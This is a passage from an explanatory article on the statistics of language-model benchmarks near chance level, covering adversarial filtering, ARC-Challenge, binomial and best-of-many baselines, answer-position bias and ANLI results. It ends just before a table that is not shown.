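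For each item, they calculated a "locally estimated headroom" score, which is the slope of the item's curve at the ability of the best model, ALBERT-XXL-v2. A high score means that a slightly better model would be noticeably more likely to get the item right. The score is low where the curve is flat, which happens when the item is either too easy or far too hard for the best model. They compared datasets by the 75th percentile of each dataset's item scores.

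Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO had the most headroom. SNLI and MNLI, the standard NLI datasets of the time, had little because strong models had largely solved them. The datasets with the hardest items were SQuAD2.0, NewsQA, QuAIL, ARC-Challenge and MC-TACO. Of these, only MC-TACO was also among the datasets with the most headroom. Vania and colleagues concluded that datasets with many hard items do not always contain items that separate strong models from weak ones.

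ANLI and ARC-Challenge both had high difficulty but only moderate discrimination at the 75th percentile, although ARC-Challenge also had a cluster of items high in both. WinoGrande, which asks which of two nouns fills a blank in a sentence, had mostly hard items and lower discrimination than datasets where a model must select a passage of text as its answer. HellaSwag had many items that were both hard and discriminating.

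On WinoGrande, where chance is 50%, all 12 small models, both sizes of the language model BERT and the multilingual model XLM-R scored between 47.6% and 55.6%. The standard error on the 633 validation items was about two points, and 13 of these 15 models were within two standard errors of chance. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored about 65% in its smaller version and 77% in its larger one. The WinoGrande results could therefore show that RoBERTa was better than the other 15 models, but gave almost no information about how those 15 ranked. On HellaSwag, where chance is 25%, the smallest models scored about 30%, BERT-Large 44% and RoBERTa-Large 84%.

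On ARC-Challenge, the same models, including both versions of RoBERTa, scored between 27.1% and 39.8%. BERT-Large scored 2.3 points higher than RoBERTa-Large, a difference of seven of the 299 validation questions, although RoBERTa-Large did better on nearly all the other datasets.

In NewsQA, where models select the answer from a text, about 16% of the items received no correct answer from any model. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses would make such items hard to identify.

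The gap between human and model scores is also a poor guide to whether a test can separate models. Across the 22 datasets with human scores, the correlation between this gap and headroom was only 0.21. Because the headroom score measures the slope at the ability of the best model in the study, a dataset with a high score may still be useless for ranking the weakest models. Vania and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis as models and datasets change.

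### Removing the items that a model finds easy

When models began to solve standard datasets, some researchers responded with adversarial filtering, which removes the items that are easy for an adversary model. In AFLite, the filtering method behind WinoGrande, researchers first train the adversary model on a small part of the data and use it to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents its content. They then split these items at random many times, each time training a simple classifier on one part and using it to predict the labels of the other. An item's predictability score is the share of the classifiers tested on it that predicted its label correctly. The researchers remove the most predictable items and repeat the splitting and scoring on the rest until too few easy items are left to remove.

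In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues adapted AFLite to filter only evaluation items. In each round, they trained 64 classifiers on training items alone and removed every evaluation item that at least 75% of the classifiers got right. They repeated this with 18 different adversary models, then scored fully trained versions of the same 18 models on each filtered set. Their data came from MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

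Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa model, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on both MNLI and SNLI, where chance is 33.3%. The order of the models changed greatly from one adversary to another.

Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations. Adversarial filtering may produce data that is unreliable for comparing models, or it may work as intended and leave a higher share of genuinely difficult items. In the second case, models perform closer to chance, and small differences in the number of correct answers change their ranks. This effect must be considerable. If 1,000 items remained after filtering, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, while adjacent models would be only 0.6 points apart if 18 of them were spread evenly from 35% to 45%.

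When a model was tested on items filtered by an adversary built from the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. Noise alone should have moved some of them up, so it does not fully explain the drops. A filter keeps the items its adversary gets wrong, and a closely related model tends to make the same mistakes.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) had raised this objection to adversarial filtering in general. They pointed out that a new model can top a filtered test by making different errors from the adversary (the model used to filter it), without making fewer. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a dataset correctly and their errors are unrelated. If a filter keeps only the items the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second 80%, although they are equally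 good. Bowman and Dahl also warned that filtering can stop a test from covering skills the task requires if the adversary has already mastered them.

Oddly, the weakest models in the experiment did slightly better on MNLI, SNLI and SocialIQA when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak adversary relies on the same rules, so its filter keeps the items on which they fail, and other weak models then score below chance. A stronger adversary gets such items right, so its filter removes them.

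Filtering also left a higher share of items with disputed labels. Five people had labelled each evaluation item in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets included only items on which at least three agreed, so agreement could not fall below 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI set, 90.6% on the items removed in the first round of the strongest filter, and 73.2% on the items that survived that filter. An item can survive because it is difficult, because it is ambiguous or because its label is wrong, and AFLite cannot distinguish these cases. A better model may be no more likely to choose the majority label on an ambiguous item, so such items add noise to the ranking however able the models are. Phang and colleagues note that disputed items can be useful if models have to predict how people's answers divide, but accuracy counts only one label per item as correct.

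The effect was weaker on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest adversaries. Phang and colleagues suspect that these tests were harder for the models to begin with, so the simple classifiers could identify fewer easy items. Stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, but the exact order continued to depend on the adversary. The two tests also had different filter settings, so question format may not explain the difference.

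The same study also took models trained only on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on ANLI, whose items are human-written rather than filtered. On ANLI's first round, about half the models scored at chance, while the stronger ones scored significantly above it. On the second and third rounds, most scored at chance, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, which ANLI's builders had used to make their adversary for those rounds, scored markedly below chance.

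AdversarialQA, a reading test that people wrote in a similar way, gave a clearer ranking. Models must find the answer in a passage, so guessing rarely helps. Nearly all of them scored above chance, and stronger models still tended to do better. The results for human-written items are less conclusive than those for filtering, because only two of the models in the study had been used as adversaries.

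### How ARC-Challenge began at the chance level

ARC-Challenge went through a much simpler filter. For *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 science questions, most with four options, from school tests for pupils aged about 8 to 13. They ran two simple programs on every question. The first searched a large collection of web text for a sentence resembling the question combined with each option, and chose the option with the best match. The second measured how much more often words from the question and each option appeared near each other than they would by chance, and chose the option with the strongest association.

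The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. A question about what a barometer measures went into the Easy Set because many web sentences connect barometers with air pressure. A question about which property of a mineral someone can determine by sight went into the Challenge Set. The answer is luster, but "mineral" appears more often with wrong options such as "hardness".

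Clark and colleagues then tested seven more systems, including neural models that had done well on SNLI and a popular reading test. One of these was the first program again, using a different collection of text.

| System | Easy Set | Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|
| Text search, new collection | 62.6% | 20.3% |
| TupleInference | 60.8% | 23.8% |
| DGEM | 59.0% | 27.1% |
| DecompAttn | 58.3% | 24.3% |
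| DGEM-OpenIE | 57.5% | 26.4% |
| BiDAF | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| TableILP | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

None of the systems was significantly better than guessing on the 1,172 Challenge test questions, where the margin of error was 2.5 points. The best system, DGEM, scored 2.1 points above guessing and led third-place BiDAF by about seven questions.

Yet the order was probably more than luck, because it was roughly the reverse of the order on the Easy Set (the rank correlation was −0.64, though with seven systems even that could be chance). Text search fell from first to last, scoring significantly below guessing, while TableILP rose from last to second. Clark and colleagues explain that nearly all the systems began by searching for sentences similar to the question, which the filter had selected against. TableILP used tables of facts instead. Text search stayed below chance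 even when given a new collection of text to search, which they attribute to the same misleading sentences appearing in both collections. As in the filtering experiment on MNLI, a system's rank partly reflected how closely it resembled the programs used to choose the questions.

ARC-Challenge was too hard to separate the leading systems of 2018, but it became useful as models improved. By 2023, it was nearly too easy to separate the leading systems. OpenAI reported a score of 96.3% for GPT-4 that year, which is about 43 errors on the test set.

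### The case for hard tests and its limit

Hard tests have advantages. Bowman and Dahl argue that models had improved so quickly that many language benchmarks could show little further progress. They add that a hard test needs fewer items to detect the same proportional drop in errors. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, and so does raising it from 98% to 98.1%. They estimate that detecting the first improvement would take a few thousand items, and detecting the second about a hundred times as many.

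The factor of a hundred overstates the difference, because random error also shrinks near 100%. The second improvement needs about 12 times as many items as the first, by the formula for two separate samples. Collecting that many more items is still expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that an NLI dataset with 500,000 items and ten labels per item would cost more than a million dollars, even on optimistic assumptions about how fast people work.

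Bowman and Dahl's argument is about tests on which good models score around 80%, and it stops holding as scores approach chance. Suppose two models can answer 94% and 97% of the items on an easy three-option test without guessing. Separating them with 80% power takes about 1,140 items. Harder items, matched to the models' ability, reduce this to about 240. But if the items are so hard that the models can answer only 3% and 6% without guessing, the number rises to 9,100, eight times as many as for the easy items. The argument also applies only to tests with reliable labels, which the filtered versions of MNLI did not have.

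Questions that need a written answer can be much harder than multiple-choice questions before models score near chance, because guesses are rarely correct. Most of the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, need a written answer. The exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, and the first models tested scored below 10%. Even these low scores included some luck, because a model whose answers vary may fail a question during screening and guess correctly in the final test. The paper therefore cautions that small changes close to zero are weak evidence of progress. Luck of this kind cannot explain later gains, such as the 37.5% that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

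## What a near-chance score says about a single model

Suppose two more invented models, F and G, take a three-option test of 1,200 items, on which guessing gives 400 correct answers on average. F gets 436 right (36.3%) and G gets 456 (38.0%). These scores alone support only the claim that both models beat chance. The claim that both have some ability at the task needs further evidence, as does the claim that G has more of it than F.

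A model that guesses uniformly at random would score at least as high as F in about 1.5% of runs and at least as high as G in about 0.04%, so luck is unlikely to explain either score. But the gap between the models is 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is too uncertain to show which one is better. The guessing formula puts the share of questions answered without guessing at about 4.5% for F and 7% for G, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4% to 8.6% and 2.9% to 11.1%.

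Beating chance doesn't prove ability either. If 36% of the items had the label "neutral", a model that gave that answer every time would get 432 right, a score that random guessing reaches less than 3% of the time.

### The exact binomial test

The exact binomial test gives the probability that an even guesser would do at least as well as the model. On *n* items with *k* options each, the probability of *c* or more correct answers is

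P(*X* ≥ *c*) = Σ C(*n*, *x*) (1/*k*)^*x* (1 − 1/*k*)^(*n* − *x*), summed from *x* = *c* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* items the guesser gets right. The test is "exact" because it adds up these probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a normal curve.

On 1,200 three-option items, a model that guesses at random has a 5.3% chance of getting at least 427 right and a 4.7% chance of getting at least 428 right. A model therefore needs 428 correct answers (35.7%) to beat chance at the 5% level. This one-sided test detects only scores above chance. To detect scores below chance as well, a tester can allow 2.5% on each side, which requires 433 or more correct answers, or 367 or fewer.

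A model that scores below 428 may still have some ability. Of the two example models from earlier sections, the one that can answer 3% of the questions without guessing would reach 428 in only about 42% of runs, and the one that can answer 6% would reach it in about 89%. The required answer format can also hide a model's ability.

A model that gets 428 answers right is probably not guessing evenly, but it may still be answering without doing the task. The expected accuracy of a model that ignores the text is the sum, over the labels, of how often it gives each label times how often that label is correct. Suppose "neutral" is correct for 45% of the items on a test, "entailment" for 30% and "contradiction" for 25%. A model that answers "neutral" 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time would score 41.5% on average, or 498 correct answers. For this model, 41.5% is a better baseline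 than 33.3%.

### The best of many attempts

The threshold of 428 applies to one model that takes the test once. If 20 guessers take it, there is about a 62% chance that at least one reaches 428, and the best of them scores about 35.9% on average. Someone who looks only at the top of a leaderboard, or at the best of 20 prompts, therefore needs a higher threshold. To keep the risk of a false success at 5%, the best of 20 must get 447 items right (37.3%). G would meet this threshold but F would not, since the best of 20 guessers matches or beats F's score about 27% of the time.

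Yauney and Mimno turn this idea into a maximum random baseline, the expected accuracy of the best of *t* guessers. If *B*(*x*) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *x* of the *n* items right, the baseline is

(1/*n*) Σ *x* [*B*(*x*)^*t* − *B*(*x* − 1)^*t*], summed from *x* = 0 to *n*.

The probability that all *t* guessers get at most *x* right is *B*(*x*)^*t*, so the term in brackets is the probability that the best one gets exactly *x*. With one guesser, the baseline is 1/*k*. The probability that the best of *t* guessers gets at least *c* right is 1 − *B*(*c* − 1)^*t*. This replaces the ordinary binomial probability when a tester reports only the best result.

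Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result most on small tests. On 100 two-option items, the best of 10 guessers scores 57.5% on average. On 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average that high.

Yauney and Mimno tried the baseline on six models with about 7 billion parameters, which they had compressed to make the setting harder. They tested the models on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of tests, with at most 200 items per task. Each prompt contained one, two or four worked examples. For each combination of model, task and number of examples, they tried up to 200 prompts with different examples and kept the best score.

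The best prompt beat 1/*k* in 255 of the 288 combinations, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the maximum random baseline. Five of the 16 tasks accounted for 51 of the 56, and eight tasks had none. Yauney and Mimno also reanalysed two published studies of prompt wording and formatting, where between 3% and 10% of the results that beat 1/*k* did not beat the maximum random baseline. One study tried only 10 prompts per task, and the other used a larger model and 1,000 items per task.

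They then tested whether the baseline predicted how well a prompt would do on new items. They split each task at random 100 times, chose the best of 200 prompts on three quarters of the items, and tested it on the remaining quarter. The chosen prompt beat 1/*k* on the new items 73% of the time. Predicting this success whenever the original score was above 1/*k* was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% when using the maximum random baseline instead.

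Yauney and Mimno nevertheless consider the higher baseline the better predictor, because it produces fewer false positives. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.80, against 0.67 for 1/*k*. For yes-or-no predictions like these, that area is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures predicted correctly. The figures imply that the 1/*k* rule correctly predicted nearly all the successes but only about a third of the failures, while the higher baseline correctly predicted about 80% of each. Which rule is better therefore depends on whether it is worse to miss a success or to predict one wrongly. The outcome was also noisy, because a quarter of a 200-item task is only 50 items, and random guessing beats 1/*k* on so few items nearly half the time.

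The baseline assumes the attempts are independent. Different prompts for one model, or different versions of one model, tend to produce similar answers, so there are fewer chances of a high score by luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated this effect for 27 attempts, the number of Llama 4 versions that Meta tested before one release. Depending on how strongly the scores correlate, the best of 27 attempts must exceed the same threshold as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

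The baseline can also be too low. On the unbalanced test described above, one of 200 prompts might make a model answer "neutral" every time. The model would then score 45% without using the text, while the best of 200 guessers choosing each label with equal probability would average only about 37.1%.

Selection inflates the top score on any leaderboard, even when scores are far above chance. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation by repeatedly drawing random sets of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each set, and measuring how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, and estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The inflation is greatest when models are close in true ability. Among 20 models that only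 guess, it accounts for the winner's entire lead of 2.5 points over chance. The worst of the 20 would score about 30.8% on average, which could look like a systematic tendency to pick wrong answers.

### Near-chance models that are not guessing

A model can score near chance by following a rule that has little to do with the question. It may repeat one label, choose one answer position more often than the others, or make the same mistake every time, such as choosing the option that shares the most words with the question.

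Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found extreme cases of models favoring a letter among 26 small open models from 2023. They asked whether various statements were true and offered the options (A) Yes, (B) No, (C) Unsure / Depends and (D) Prefer not to answer. Thirteen models wrote "A" for most or all of the statements, although "Yes" was correct for only about 5%. When Khatun and Brown instead took each model's most probable letter as its answer, 17 models chose mostly or only "A". They then shuffled the options, and 11 of the 13 models that had written "A" spread their choices across the four answers, so these models had been following the letter rather than the word "Yes".

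Newer small models can still strongly favor certain answer positions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) created four versions of MMLU, each with the correct answer always in the same position. When given five worked examples and prompted to answer directly, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower with every correct answer at (B) than with every correct answer at (A). When the prompt asked it to reason first, the largest gap between versions was about 5 points. For GPT-5.2, a much larger model, the largest gap in any of the four prompt settings was 8.1 points.

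The ordinary MMLU test hides these differences because its correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions. A model that always chose (A) would score 100% on one of the four versions, 0% on the other three, and about 25% on the ordinary test.

Answer habits can also change during training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, says its team dropped BoolQ from the evaluation suite because models usually swung between predicting the majority and the minority answer. On a set where "yes" is correct 62% of the time, a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would fall from 62% to 38% with no change in reading ability. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that, among models with about 13 billion parameters, the spread of BoolQ scores between models was only 1.18 times the variation between late training checkpoints of a single model.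 That variation was small, so the swings must have been far from complete at this stage, but the differences between models were almost as small.

A near-chance model's answers may vary less than guesses would. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) compared eight copies of a 410-million-parameter model, each trained with a different random seed. On their measure of variation between copies, pure guessing should give about 0.32. The model scored near chance on MMLU, but the variation there was only 0.20, and they conclude that its answers were essentially deterministic. The copies varied more on HellaSwag, at 0.62, even though the model was right about half the time on a typical item, well above the chance level of 25%.

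The MMLU result needs some caution because the paper describes the underlying scores as probabilities in one place and as right-or-wrong results in another. If they are probabilities, a model that always gave the options nearly equal probabilities would look steady even if its top choice kept changing.

A near-chance score that stays the same from run to run is not evidence of ability, because a model that always answers "neutral" also gets the same score every time. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing models that interpret images and video, likewise treats small variation across seeds as evidence that scores are reproducible, not as a basis for judging whether two models differ.

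### Checks for answer habits

Testers can detect these habits by counting how often a model gives each answer, calculating its accuracy for each correct label, and shuffling the options. The table shows why one check may not be enough. Its three invented models each score 33.3% on an NLI test with 400 items per label.

| Model's behaviour | Answers given: entailment / neutral / contradiction | Accuracy on each label |
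|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly | 400 / 400 / 400 | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| Always answers "neutral" | 0 / 1,200 / 0 | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| Swaps "entailment" and "contradiction" | 400 / 400 / 400 | 0% / 100% / 0% |

The model that swaps two labels can distinguish all three relations perfectly. Its answer counts look like a guesser's, and its per-label accuracy looks like that of the model that always answers "neutral", so identifying it requires both checks.

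*PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research literature. The system scored 84% on 50 multiple-choice questions, but chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. If the correct letters were evenly spread, counts this uneven would have a probability of about 1.5% under a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) uses the total variation distance to measure how much a model favors some labels over others. For each label, it takes the absolute difference between the label's share of the model's answers and its share of the correct answers, then halves the sum of these differences. The result is 0 if the shares match and 0.67 if the model always gives the same answer on a balanced three-label test. Llama-3.1-8B never answered "contradiction" on the NLI questions when its prompt included two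 worked examples. On SNLI, its distance was 0.33 and its accuracy was 49%.

Uneven answer counts show that a model favors one label, but it may still have some ability to do the task. Bhatt and Ivanova corrected for this bias by averaging the log-probability a model gave each label over 100 balanced examples, then subtracting that average from the label's log-probability on the other questions. Before the correction, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer about 91% of the time on a yes/no version of bAbI, a reading test, and scored 59.0%. The correction raised its score by 28.9 points. On the four groups of MMLU subjects, its accuracy changed by less than a point. A correction calculated for one model or prompt rarely worked for another, so testers have to recalculate it each time.

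In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a small Qwen model had to decide whether strings were palindromes. It was right on 43.0% of the palindromes and 96.5% of the other strings. It mostly erred by answering "no" too often, but its overall score of about 70% could also have come from scattered errors.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-label accuracies, and a constant answer always scores exactly 1/*k* on it. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. A rule that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 99.0%, higher than the 94.9% of a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positive cases. The rule's balanced accuracy is 50.0%, while the screening model's is 87.5%. On BoolQ, always answering "yes" has an accuracy of 62% but would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

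For two-label tests, signal detection theory separates a model's ability to tell the labels apart (*d′*) from its bias toward one answer (the criterion, *c*). *FriendBench* (2026) applied both measures to models and people judging whether two people know each other. One Gemini model working from audio correctly labelled 93.8% of pairs of strangers but only 39.6% of familiar pairs, with a criterion of 0.86 toward "stranger". People's criterion stayed within 0.23 of zero.

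When a question is asked again with the options in a different order, a model that keeps choosing the same letter is following the position, while one that keeps choosing the same text is responding to the content, even if its answer is wrong. *PageRecall* asked each question in three orders and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy on its development questions from 85.4% to 90.2%. This gain came from only two changed answers.

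*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare accuracy before and after shuffling the options, and a chi-squared test to check how often models choose each letter. Near chance, accuracy alone could miss a preference for one letter, because a model that always picks (A) on a four-option test scores about 25% in any random order. Testers therefore need to compare the model's answers across orders as well. In NLI, where every item has the same labels, they can change the order or names of the labels in the prompt.

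## Adversarial NLI: scores at and below chance

When ANLI appeared in 2019, most models scored near or below its chance level of 33%. Some language models now score above 70%. The early results include scores far too low to come from guessing, and a case where the weaker of two models scored higher by a statistically significant margin. Both result from how people collected the items.

### How writers, models and verifiers made the test

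In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), paid online workers, called writers, wrote the items. Each writer received a short text and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement that fitted the label. The adversary model then labelled the statement, and the writer saw the probability it gave each label. Writers kept trying new statements until the model chose the wrong label, with up to five tries per text in round 1 and ten in later rounds. They earned a bonus for each statement that the model mislabelled and that other people confirmed.

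Other workers, called verifiers, checked every statement that had fooled the model. If the first two agreed with the writer, the item counted as a genuine error by the model. If they disagreed with each other, a third broke the tie. For example, one text contrasts melee weapons, which are used hand to hand, with ranged weapons. The writer labeled the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" a contradiction, but the model answered entailment. One verifier chose contradiction and another chose neutral, and the third broke the tie by choosing contradiction.

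Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, training the adversary on more data each time. (FEVER, in the table, is a fact-checking dataset.)

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its NLI training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of texts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides |
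| Adversary disagreed with writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Verifiers confirmed the error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The test sets contain only confirmed model errors. In round 3, the adversary's label matched the writer's on about 83% of all the statements tried, yet the adversary scored 20.4% on the test. A low ANLI score therefore measures performance on a small, selected group of statements, and the same model may correctly label most of what people write about such texts.

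Nie and colleagues also balanced the labels. The round 3 test has 402 entailment items, 402 neutral items and 396 contradiction items. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores at most 33.5%, which, unlike on BoolQ, is almost no better than random guessing.

### Why some models score below chance

BERT scored exactly 0% on round 1 because the test consists of items it had got wrong. For the later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. A RoBERTa model could then get an item right that had fooled one of the others. Even so, these models scored only 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, so most of the items must have exploited weaknesses that the models shared.

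The guessing formula from the earlier sections needs another term to describe this. Suppose a model knows a share *s* of the answers, makes the adversary's mistake on a share *t* of the items, and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s* − *t*)/3.

A model that can't solve any of the items and scores 20.4% would have to repeat the adversary's mistakes on about 39% of them. If it can solve some, it would have to repeat more mistakes to score that low.

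The formula also shows that a model can score 33% on ANLI without guessing on every item. A model that knows 10% of the answers, repeats the adversary's mistakes on 20% of the items and guesses on the rest has an expected score of 33.3%, the same as a model that knows nothing. On an ordinary three-choice test, a model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses on the rest would score 40%. An adversarial test can therefore miss ability that another test of the same length would detect.

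An experiment by Nie and colleagues shows that the texts misled RoBERTa on round 3. They trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI and MNLI in the usual way and another on the statements alone, without the texts they refer to. On round 3, the model given the texts scored 22.1%, and the model given only the statements scored 32.2%. The ten-point gap is more than five times its standard error. On round 1, where BERT was the adversary, the texts helped, and RoBERTa scored 47.6% with them and 33.1% without.

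The effect remains when we look at probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) sorted the development items, a separate set for use while building models, by the kind of reasoning they require. They then measured the average probability that one of the round 3 adversaries gave to the correct label. On round 3, this average was between 0.20 and 0.25 for every main kind of reasoning, below the one third that a model would give if it assigned all three labels equal probability.

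### Two comparisons from the original results

On round 2, BERT scored 28.9% after training on SNLI and MNLI, and 32.6% when Nie and colleagues added the training data from round 1. If the two scores are independent, the 3.7-point gap has a standard error of 2.1 points and is not significant (*p* ≈ 0.07).

A paired test might reach a different conclusion, because both models started from the same BERT and shared most of their training data. The gap would be significant if exactly one of the two models was right on fewer than about 356 of the 1,000 items. The expected number for independent models is about 427, but the actual number cannot be calculated from the two percentages alone.

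Even a significant gap would be weak evidence that the extra data taught BERT to do the task, because both scores are below chance, the lower by about three standard errors and the higher by half a standard error. The extra training may only have stopped BERT from making some of the mistakes it shared with RoBERTa, leaving it to guess on those items.

After training on SNLI and MNLI only, BERT scored 28.8% on round 3 and RoBERTa scored 22.1%. This gap of 6.7 points is 3.8 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to come from the choice of items. Yet with the same training, RoBERTa did better on ordinary NLI tests, scoring 90.8% on MNLI against BERT's 86.7%, and 92.6% on SNLI against 91.3%.

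RoBERTa did worse on round 3 because the writers spent that round looking for statements that fooled RoBERTa models. The RoBERTa model that scored 22.1% came from the same pretrained model as the ones they were trying to fool, though it was not one of them. In the filtering experiments on MNLI, sharing a pretrained model with the adversary was also enough to lower a model's rank.

The order would probably hold on other items collected in the same way, because new items written to fool RoBERTa would also put it at a disadvantage. Collecting more of them would only make the misleading order more certain. A fair comparison depends on how people chose the items, and standard errors don't reflect that.

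Training on ANLI data raised the scores but did not remove the disadvantage. Nie and colleagues trained three models on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. One of them, XLNet, had not been used as an adversary when the ANLI data was collected.

| Model | Round 1 (adversary: BERT) | Round 2 (adversary: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (adversary: RoBERTa) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
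| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

RoBERTa leads XLNet by 6.2 points on round 1 and trails it by 3.9 on round 3. The round 3 gap is just short of statistical significance, but the shift of about 10 points between rounds is 3.5 times its standard error. The new kinds of text in round 3 could explain some of this shift. Nie and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's deficit to general weaknesses that more training examples cannot fix. Williams and colleagues compared more models, excluding the round 3 adversary, and found "no clear winner" on that round.

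These scores are well above 33%, but they do not show that the models compared the statement with the text. A RoBERTa model trained on the same data, but shown only the statements, scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. That is 2.6 and 1.6 points below the full model, and neither gap is significant. People phrase true, false and uncertain statements differently even when they are trying to fool a model, and a model trained on ANLI learns some of these differences. For such a model, the baseline to beat is about 46% on round 2 and 43% on round 3.

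### GPT-3 and the large models that followed

In 2020, OpenAI tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on ANLI without training them on the task. The prompt contained zero, one or 50 worked examples. With 50 examples, the seven smaller models scored between 32.7% and 36.0% on round 3, and the largest scored 40.2%, which OpenAI described as "signs of life".

The order of the seven smaller models contains almost no information. The standard deviation of their scores is about 1.0 points, less than the 1.4 points that sampling error alone would produce on 1,200 items. The smallest scored 35.0%, and the largest of the seven, with about 100 times as many parameters, scored 34.5%. On round 2, the smallest GPT-3 scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter version, 35.7% to 34.0%.

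OpenAI put the round 3 development set at 1,500 items and the standard deviation of a score at 1.2 points, but Nie and colleagues list 1,200 items for both the development and test sets. With 1,200 items, the standard error is 1.36 points at chance and 1.42 points at 40.2%. The correction makes little difference to the main result of 40.2%, which is still about five standard errors above chance.

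The result also holds after allowing for the number of scores OpenAI reported. Eight models, three rounds and three kinds of prompt give 72 scores, and the best of 72 random guessers would score just under 37% on average. Luck could therefore explain the largest GPT-3's best score on round 1, 36.8%, but not its 40.2% on round 3. But the improvement appeared only when the prompt included several examples. With no examples, the same model scored 34.5% on round 3, and with one example it scored 35.1%.

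Later models of that generation were sometimes far enough apart to compare. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model that Microsoft and Nvidia built in 2021, scored 39.6% on round 2 with examples in the prompt. It led GPT-3 by 5.6 points, which is 2.6 times the standard error. BLOOM and OPT, two large open models, were less than a point apart when Bloomberg compared them with its own model in 2023. Detecting a true difference of one point near chance would take about 35,000 items, more than ten times the number in the three ANLI test sets combined.

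### What stronger models score

ANLI scores began to differ clearly between language models once the models were good enough. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and three Mistral models on the round 3 development set. All six were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

Without examples in the prompt, all six models did poorly. A single example improved their accuracy considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten. With examples, the Llama models ranked clearly by size, and the larger models of both families far outperformed a BERT model trained for the task, though no model exceeded 70%.

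Part of the models' failure without examples was probably due to the answer format rather than the difficulty of the test. A few examples cannot teach a model much about inference, so they more likely showed it what kind of answer the prompt required.

Madaan and colleagues also trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and tested them at checkpoints during training. On ANLI, the larger model started to improve only after about 250 billion tokens and passed the trained BERT model after 500 billion. They measured how steadily it improved with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the checkpoints with the order of their scores. For ANLI accuracy, tau was 0.67, which means that the later checkpoint scored lower in about one pair out of six.

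They think the benchmark may be unsuitable for comparing checkpoints that are close together. Some of the disorder was unavoidable because the model showed no ability on the benchmark during the first eighth of its training, so the order of those checkpoints was random. A score based on the probability of the correct answer did even worse, at 0.47.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports the most recent results, from tests of eight language models in November 2026. The table gives each model's average over the three rounds and its lead over the next model. The standard errors assume the models are independent, so they are probably somewhat too large.

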